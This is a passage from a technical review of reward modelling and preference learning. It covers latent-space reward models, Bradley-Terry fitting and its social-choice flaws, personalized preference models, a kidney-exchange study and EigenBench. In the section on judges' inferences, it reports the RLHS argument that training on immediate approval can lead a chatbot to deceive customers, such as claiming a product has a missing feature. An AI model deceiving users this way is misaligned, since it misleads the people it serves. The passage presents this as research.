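share of video i = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(scoreⱼ)

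This is Luce's rule for choosing from a set, and the missing term cancels. With these shares as the reward, the smaller generator's score on a standard benchmark for the amount of movement in its videos rose from 65.2 to 73.5, compared with 67.8 with PAVRM.

One weakness is that the method adds noise to a finished video instead of using the noisy latents the generator produced while making it. The error therefore measures how well the trained model can reconstruct the video, which may differ from how good each generation step was.

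### Latent spaces inside language models

A language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, also form a latent space, even though the model has no separate encoder like an image generator's. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this space to limit how far preference training changes a model. They argue that the usual KL penalty measures the wrong distance because it compares token probabilities. For example, the tokens in "Hi there" are more similar to those in "Hit there" than to those in "Good morning to you", which is closer in meaning.

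Their method, GANPO, adds a second penalty to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO + λ × (divergence between the policy's hidden states and the reference model's)

The probability density of hidden states can't be computed, so two discriminators estimate the divergence, as in a GAN. Each learns to tell the two models' hidden states apart, one on preferred replies and the other on rejected replies, while the policy learns to make them hard to tell apart.

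On the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2, GANPO raised length-corrected win rates from 27.8% to 29.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 32.3% to 33.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When added to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, it raised them by 0.7 and 2.2 points. Scores for mathematics, knowledge and factual accuracy hardly changed.

Jiang and colleagues also used a discriminator to score replies that the smaller model had generated with very high randomness. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with those of a stronger reward model, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data. With even more randomness, the correlations were 0.52 and −0.50. Such replies are often incoherent, and a discriminator that has learned what the reference model's hidden states look like should be good at detecting that. The test doesn't show that the discriminator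 could choose between two coherent replies. GANPO may also preserve the reference model's faults, since it rewards staying close to that model.

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, use hidden computation to make a judge faster. They start with a language model that reads two replies and a list of criteria, writes an assessment and then names the better reply. LatentGRM, their version, replaces each run of about eight tokens in the assessment with one continuous state, a weighted mixture of token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens). An encoder first compresses 35,612 written assessments in this way. The judge then learns to generate these states itself and to output "Response A" or "Response B".

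With five votes per pair, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 69.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for a judge that was trained on the same data but wrote out its assessments. On the four benchmarks where Yuan and colleagues measured speed, the 8-billion-parameter version's assessments were about one-ninth as long as the other judge's, and it ran six to seven times faster.

Compression makes the reasoning harder to check, so they tested whether the states carried information about the criteria. For 398 pairs, they changed one criterion to favour a particular reply, which shifted the judge's log-odds towards that reply by 4.58 on average. When they restored the original criterion but kept the states generated under the altered one, the shift was still 2.75, so the states carry a good part of the effect. A separate interpreter also identified almost perfectly which criteria each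 reply had met, but it was tested on states compressed from written assessments, not on states the judge had generated itself.

### Which of these are Bradley-Terry scores?

| Method | One score per output | Model of choice | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Reward Model | Yes | Bradley-Terry | People, after filtering |
| DiNa-LRM | Yes | Thurstone, with a different loss | People |
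| Latent Reward Registers | Yes | Thurstone | Two reward models |
| GenRM-Flow | Yes | Bradley-Terry, if trained with DPO | People |
| GANPO's discriminators | Yes | None | Which model produced the hidden states |
| LatentGRM | No | None | An existing preference dataset |

Thurstone's model usually gives almost the same results as Bradley-Terry, but DiNa-LRM doesn't fit it by maximum likelihood. If P is the probability that the model gives to the judge's actual choice, its loss is 1 − √P instead of −ln P. This limits the damage from a wrong label. At P = 0.01, the loss is 0.9 instead of 4.6. It also distorts the probabilities. If judges choose the first of two outputs with probability q, the average loss is lowest when

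P / (1 − P) = [q / (1 − q)]²

where P is now the predicted probability of choosing the first output. A 20–10 result would lead to a prediction of 80% instead of 67%. The order is right, but the differences between scores are too large.

GenRM-Flow's score depends on how the generator was trained. Fu and colleagues also describe versions that use IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between scores, or that imitate the preferred videos. Neither version fits the Bradley-Terry formula.

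GANPO leaves the Bradley-Terry part of DPO unchanged but adds a penalty that shifts the optimum, so beta times the log-ratio no longer exactly recovers the score. Like Bradley-Terry, its discriminators apply the logistic function to a difference, here between one hidden state's value and the average value for the other model. The similarity is only formal, because the discriminators mostly learn which model a hidden state came from.

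LatentGRM compares two replies without scoring each one separately, so its verdicts can form cycles. Yuan and colleagues test both orders of the replies. To rank four replies, a developer would have to run LatentGRM on all six pairs in both orders and then fit Bradley-Terry scores to the 12 verdicts.

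## Judges who disagree, and whether scores measure values

Preference datasets usually pool many people's choices, and most of the methods described so far fit one set of scores to all of them. This makes disagreement between judges look like indecision. If 60% of judges firmly prefer A to B and the rest firmly prefer B, the pooled labels are the same as if every judge were unsure and picked A 60% of the time.

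### Ten judges and the Borda count

Suppose ten judges each compare every pair of answers A, B and C once. Six rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other four rank them B, C, A. The best-fitting strengths are about 3.46 for A, 4.69 for B and 1 for C.

| Pair | Judges' choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% choose A | 42% choose A |
| A or C | 60% choose A | 78% choose A |
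| B or C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

The model ranks B first, even though six out of ten judges prefer A to every other answer, so A beats each of them by majority vote.

B comes first because it has the most wins, with 14 against 12 for A and 4 for C. When judges compare all pairs equally often, an answer with more wins always gets a higher score. This follows from the win equations, which make each answer's expected wins equal its observed wins. If we add an imaginary contest between each answer and itself, worth half a win per judge, every answer faces the same three opponents. Its expected wins then depend only on its own score and rise with it.

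The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter's ranking gives an option one point for every option below it, and the option with the most points wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count whenever the choices depend on something missing from the model's input, such as who the judge was. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins by 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five people rank blue first.

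In the ten-judge example, the case for the Borda count is that nobody ranks B last, while four judges rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers that a narrow majority prefers. It also reports the classic criticism that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

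The result also depends on which other answers are in the dataset, which is harder to defend. Suppose a developer adds a copy of A with a spelling mistake, and all ten judges rank it just below A. A's total rises to 22 wins and B's to 18, so A now comes first, although no judge has changed their mind about A or B. Such near-copies are common because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. Near-copies then share their weight, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

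Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the six judges who favour A pretended to rank B last, the totals would be 12 for A, 10 for C and 8 for B, and A would win.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. In the example, this would put A first, because A wins both of its majority votes. However, it would also treat the 6–4 preference for A over B as equal to the unanimous preference for B over C.

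### Lukewarm coffee

A compromise between judges who disagree can please nobody. Dumoulin and colleagues showed this by simulating two judges, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. For each comparison, the program drew two temperatures at random and picked one judge to choose between them, without recording which judge it picked. A generator trained on the pooled choices produced lukewarm coffee, which neither judge liked.

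The fitted score depends on total wins across both judges. Between their two favourite temperatures, making the coffee slightly hotter gains wins with one judge and loses nearly as many with the other, so the score is almost flat there instead of having a peak at each favourite.

They found the same effect with sentences. One simulated judge preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other preferred sentences of 30 to 50. A language model trained on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model trained on either judge's choices alone. When a single judge liked both short and long sentences, the trained model learned to write both, so the failure came from mixing the judges' choices rather than from having two good lengths.

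### When the model overrules a unanimous preference

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, compares voting rules by the axioms they satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of these to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if every judge prefers one output to another, the preferred one gets the higher score.
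- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking, and the reward model is able to express that ranking, the scores follow it.

The ten-judge example violates the second axiom because the majority's ranking is A, B, C. It satisfies the first, as does every Bradley-Terry fit in which each output has its own adjustable score and judges compare all pairs equally often. If every judge prefers one output to another, the preferred output wins every comparison between the two and wins at least as often against each of the other outputs, so it gets the higher score.

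Reward models calculate every output's score from the same parameters instead of fitting a separate score for each output. Ge and colleagues studied models that multiply each of an output's features by a weight and add up the results, like the scalar head of a reward model whose other layers are frozen. They proved that fitting such a model with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both axioms, even if every judge compares every pair.

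*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example of the cause. In a version with numbers, a single judge weights accuracy at 0.5 and warmth at 1. The model scores answers as w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × warmth, where w₁² + w₂² must equal 1.

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Judge's value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
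| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The judge prefers J to H, but the fitted model ranks H higher. Two of the three comparisons involve G, which is far more accurate than the others, so the loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on accuracy. J and H are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds little to the loss. With several judges, the weights need no explicit limit, because disagreement between the judges helps keep them small. Large weights produce confident predictions, which greatly increase the loss when some judges choose the other option.

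Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail for more flexible models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. They tailored each counterexample to the size of the model, so the results don't show that such failures are common. The axiom also applies only when judges are unanimous, which is rare when there are many of them. It matters more if the "judges" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because the reward model could then give the higher score to an answer that is worse on every principle.

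They propose changing the data so that the differences between compared outputs are equally large and point in all directions equally often. With linear rewards, this restores Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, but majority consistency can still fail. Ge and colleagues instead propose a rule that considers the outputs the model can rank first and chooses the one that wins the most majority votes. The rule fills each later position the same way and never overrules a unanimous preference. It satisfies both axioms, but they did not train a generator with it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programming to find weights that satisfy both axioms and rank first any output that beats all the others by majority vote.

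According to a more reassuring result cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), reward training follows majority preferences if a single judge labels each comparison. But the recorded majority on a pair is then one person's choice, which may not match what most judges prefer. In the ten-judge example, a randomly chosen judge would prefer B to A 40% of the time.

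No voting rule satisfies every reasonable axiom, and *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two impossibility theorems to preference training. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no ranking rule can at once respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid making one voter a dictator. Amartya Sen proved that a rule that accepts all possible preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee at most one person the final say over their own private matters. The comparison with voting is imperfect because an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while a generator has a vast number of possible outputs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the generator also changes as developers collect data.

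### Comparisons don't show how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10 units. The average user gains 1.2 units, but four out of five users choose the reply without the information, so Bradley-Terry training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

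If users rated the benefit to themselves on a common scale, averaging the ratings would give the right answer. Comparisons can't guarantee this, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that for any method of learning from pooled comparisons, there are cases in which its scores rank the options differently from their average benefit. They also showed that Bradley-Terry scores give the right order when the differences between judges amount to independent random variation with the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because its benefit varies far more between users than that of an ordinary sentence.

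A system that gives more weight to intense preferences may cater to the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous.

Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how much benefit is lost. They assume that each judge's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and that the judge prefers one response to another with probability σ(η × the difference in benefit), so a larger η means more consistent choices. In the worst case, when η is large, the best response's average benefit is at least about η times the Borda winner's. An earlier section described the target when preferences form a cycle as the policy that no other policy beats on average. This policy reduces the worst-case ratio to about η/2, and no other rule that sees only one anonymous comparison per judge can guarantee better. In the ten-judge example, it always gives answer A.

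Collecting more than one comparison from each judge also helps. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups strongly disagree. If each judge compares the same pair twice, indifferent judges contradict themselves about half the time and committed ones almost never. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population.

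### Detecting disagreement without knowing the judges

A reward model can estimate how much people disagree about an output even without the judges' identities. Siththaranjan and colleagues train it to predict a distribution of scores for each output, for example by predicting a mean and a variance. They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, in which some judges were told to choose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one.

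They then gave each reward model pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The table shows how often the model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it identified the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts. The "cautious score" is close to the bottom of the predicted range, so it penalises replies that people might disagree about.

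| Training data and score | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices, ordinary score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices, ordinary score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of predicted range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the cautious score roughly halved the errors on jailbreaks but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. The method shows that people disagree about an output, but it can't predict what a particular person would choose.

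### Models of individual judges

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each judge a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that describes their preferences. The choice model is still Bradley-Terry, but the scores depend on z:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))

An encoder network reads a few of the judge's past comparisons and estimates z, along with how uncertain the estimate is. The system can use this uncertainty to choose the questions that would reveal most about a new user. Poddar and colleagues report that the method predicts the rewards of users with conflicting preferences 10% to 25% better than earlier methods. It needs several comparisons known to come from the same judge, but no personal information.

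The reward model can also learn to make no use of z. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that this happened when each judge supplied little data and the scoring network was very flexible. The method then scored outputs the same way for every judge. Their remedy adds imaginary judges who make exactly the opposite choices to the real ones, which gives the encoder clear differences to learn from.

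An older idea from psychology is the ideal-point model. It places outputs and judges in the same space and assumes that each judge prefers whichever output is closer to an ideal point a:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = h(|y₂ − a|² − |y₁ − a|²)

where h is an increasing function such as the logistic. In the coffee example, one judge's ideal might be 5°C and the other's 65°C. Both would choose coffee at 35°C over the other's favourite, but neither would like it best.

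In *PAL* (2024), Chen, Rege and colleagues assume that each person's ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, so adding a new user only requires learning that person's weights. The method also learns the space itself from the comparisons. On a dataset of summaries and on Pick-a-Pic's images, small networks of this kind were about as accurate as much larger reward models.

Many public datasets don't show which choices came from the same person, which makes such methods hard to test. Dumoulin and colleagues tried to separate their two simulated judges without this information. They succeeded with coffee but not with sentences, and they had to specify the number of judges in advance.

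A developer who models judges individually must still decide whose preferences to satisfy. Giving each user a separate policy means nobody has to compromise, but Halpern and colleagues warn that this may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. A single policy for everyone still requires a rule for combining the individual scores.

### From "chosen more often" to "better"

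Treating a score as a measure of value requires two inferences. The first is that if judges choose A more often than B, they think A is better. The second is that if they think A is better, it is better.

The first inference can fail if judges are careless, tired or biased towards whichever option appears first. It also depends on what judges are asked. In Anthropic's dataset, a judge who chose the more helpful reply may have thought the other one better overall. Instructions can also create agreement. *PAL* reports that strict guidelines for judges have removed much of the natural disagreement from existing datasets. If judges follow a guideline that shorter answers are better, their choices show that they understood it, whether or not they like short answers.

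The second inference can fail even if judges are sincere, because they may not know how an answer will turn out. A chatbot might tell a customer that a product has a feature it lacks, and the customer may prefer that answer to an honest one until the product arrives. *RLHS* (2025) argues that training on immediate approval can therefore encourage deception. It instead collects feedback after a model has simulated what happens following the conversation. Chatbots trained on this feedback served users' underlying interests better than ones trained on immediate feedback. The simulation makes judgements better informed, but it has to be accurate.

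Some choices affect people other than the judge. In the Pell Grant example, every user honestly and correctly reports which reply is more useful to them, but it is doubtful that the reply most of them prefer is the better one for a college adviser to give.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Rachel Freedman and colleagues used Bradley-Terry scores for an explicitly moral decision in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm finds a set of swaps that maximizes the number of transplants. Several sets often tie, and the choice among them determines which patients receive a kidney.

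The researchers first asked people which characteristics should count. They then described patients by three that people considered acceptable: age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). These combine into eight types of patient. Nearly 300 people decided who should get the kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs, and the researchers fitted one set of strengths to everyone's choices.

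| Age | Drinking | Other health problems | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | None | 1 |
| 30 | Light | Cancer in remission | 0.24 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 0.10 |
| 70 | Light | None | 0.07 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 0.04 |
| 70 | Light | Cancer in remission | 0.02 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 0.01 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The algorithm used the strengths only to choose among sets with the largest possible number of transplants, so giving priority to some patients didn't reduce the total in any round of matching. In simulations, the strengths significantly affected which types of patient received kidneys, but their exact values mattered little beyond the order they implied.

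Fitted strengths are easy to misread. A healthy light drinker has a strength of 1 at age 30 and 0.07 at age 70. This means that about 93% of people would choose the younger patient, not that they consider the younger patient's life 14 times as valuable. If everyone thought age mattered only slightly but always chose the younger patient, the fitted ratio would be infinite.

The strengths also don't show why people chose as they did. Someone might give heavy drinkers lower priority because they expect the transplant to fail sooner, or because they blame the drinkers for their illness. A hospital might accept the first reason and reject the second, but both lead to the same choice. Pooling the choices also hides any minority who thought that age or drinking should not count at all. The study is strongest where it doesn't rely on comparisons alone, because people said which characteristics were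 acceptable before they made their choices.

### EigenBench: comparisons against stated values

Telling the judge which values to apply also clarifies what a choice means. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) does this with language models as both contestants and judges. The judge reads a "constitution", a list of criteria for a value such as kindness. Two other models, which are not given the criteria, reply to the same question, and the judge comments on each reply before choosing one or declaring a tie. The judge sees the replies in both orders, and if it picks a different winner each time, the result counts as a tie.

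The choices go into Davidson's version of the Bradley-Terry model, which allows ties. Each contestant j has a vector vⱼ and each judge i has a vector uᵢ, and j's score in the eyes of i is their product uᵢ·vⱼ. Judges can therefore interpret the same constitution differently. From these scores, the method calculates Tᵢⱼ, the share of judge i's trust that goes to model j. The final ratings solve

tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ Tᵢⱼ

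so a judge's opinion counts for more if the other judges rate that model highly. This assumes that models that behave more kindly are also better judges of kindness. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for every trait. Plain-spoken models, for example, may not be better at recognising plain speaking.

One study compared eight language models on kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, an environmental philosophy, using about 30,000 judgements for each. In a separate test, the researchers trained a small Llama model to follow a constitution about being loving. Its rating rose from 1426 to 1573 on an Elo scale, which corresponds to about 2.3 times its earlier share of the trust. The method can therefore detect a deliberate change in a model's character.

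To test whether the judges' consensus is meaningful, Chang and colleagues applied the method to difficult science questions without giving the judges the answers. The resulting ranking of 15 models had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the models' accuracy. Kindness has no answer key, so they asked people to judge the replies. The language models' ratings differed from a person's by about as much as two people's ratings differed from each other. This result is encouraging, but it would also hold if people disagreed widely about kindness.

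The ratings depended on the questions. Grok 4 came fourth of five models for kindness on questions from the online forum Reddit, but second on questions that volunteers had written for a chatbot. Rewording the constitution changed the ratings less. When five different models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles, no rating had a standard deviation of more than 16 points.

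EigenBench measures how well a model's replies match a stated set of values, as judged by other models. That is a clearer claim than "people prefer this model", but it leaves open whether the values are good. For example, a model with a high rating for conservatism will please only some people.

### Are preferences the right thing to measure?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences do not adequately represent human values. They object first that a preference leaves out the content of the value behind it, as the reasons about heavy drinkers illustrate. Second, some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Someone choosing between an honest reply and a kind one may think that neither is better but that they are not equally good either. The Bradley-Terry model can only treat this as a small difference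 in score. Their third objection is that some preferences are cruel or prejudiced, and a theory of how to satisfy preferences does not show which ones are acceptable.

They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. For instance, a college adviser's duties would probably include telling students about financial aid, regardless of what most users prefer to read. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) similarly disputes the claim that a model conforms to human values because paid workers ranked its outputs for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

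The main argument for comparisons is that people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at describing it. Halpern and colleagues point out that such judgements rely on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs that are nearly impossible to write down. For example, a standard such as "be honest but tactful" does not settle how to tell someone their novel is dull, but a thoughtful judge might settle it by comparing two draft replies. Comparisons can also reveal consequences of a standard that its writers didn't expect.

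Both arguments can be right because they concern different tasks. Comparisons are good evidence about which of two replies better meets a standard that the judges understand and accept. They are much weaker evidence about what the standard should be, because a judge who can only pick the better of two replies cannot object to the question.
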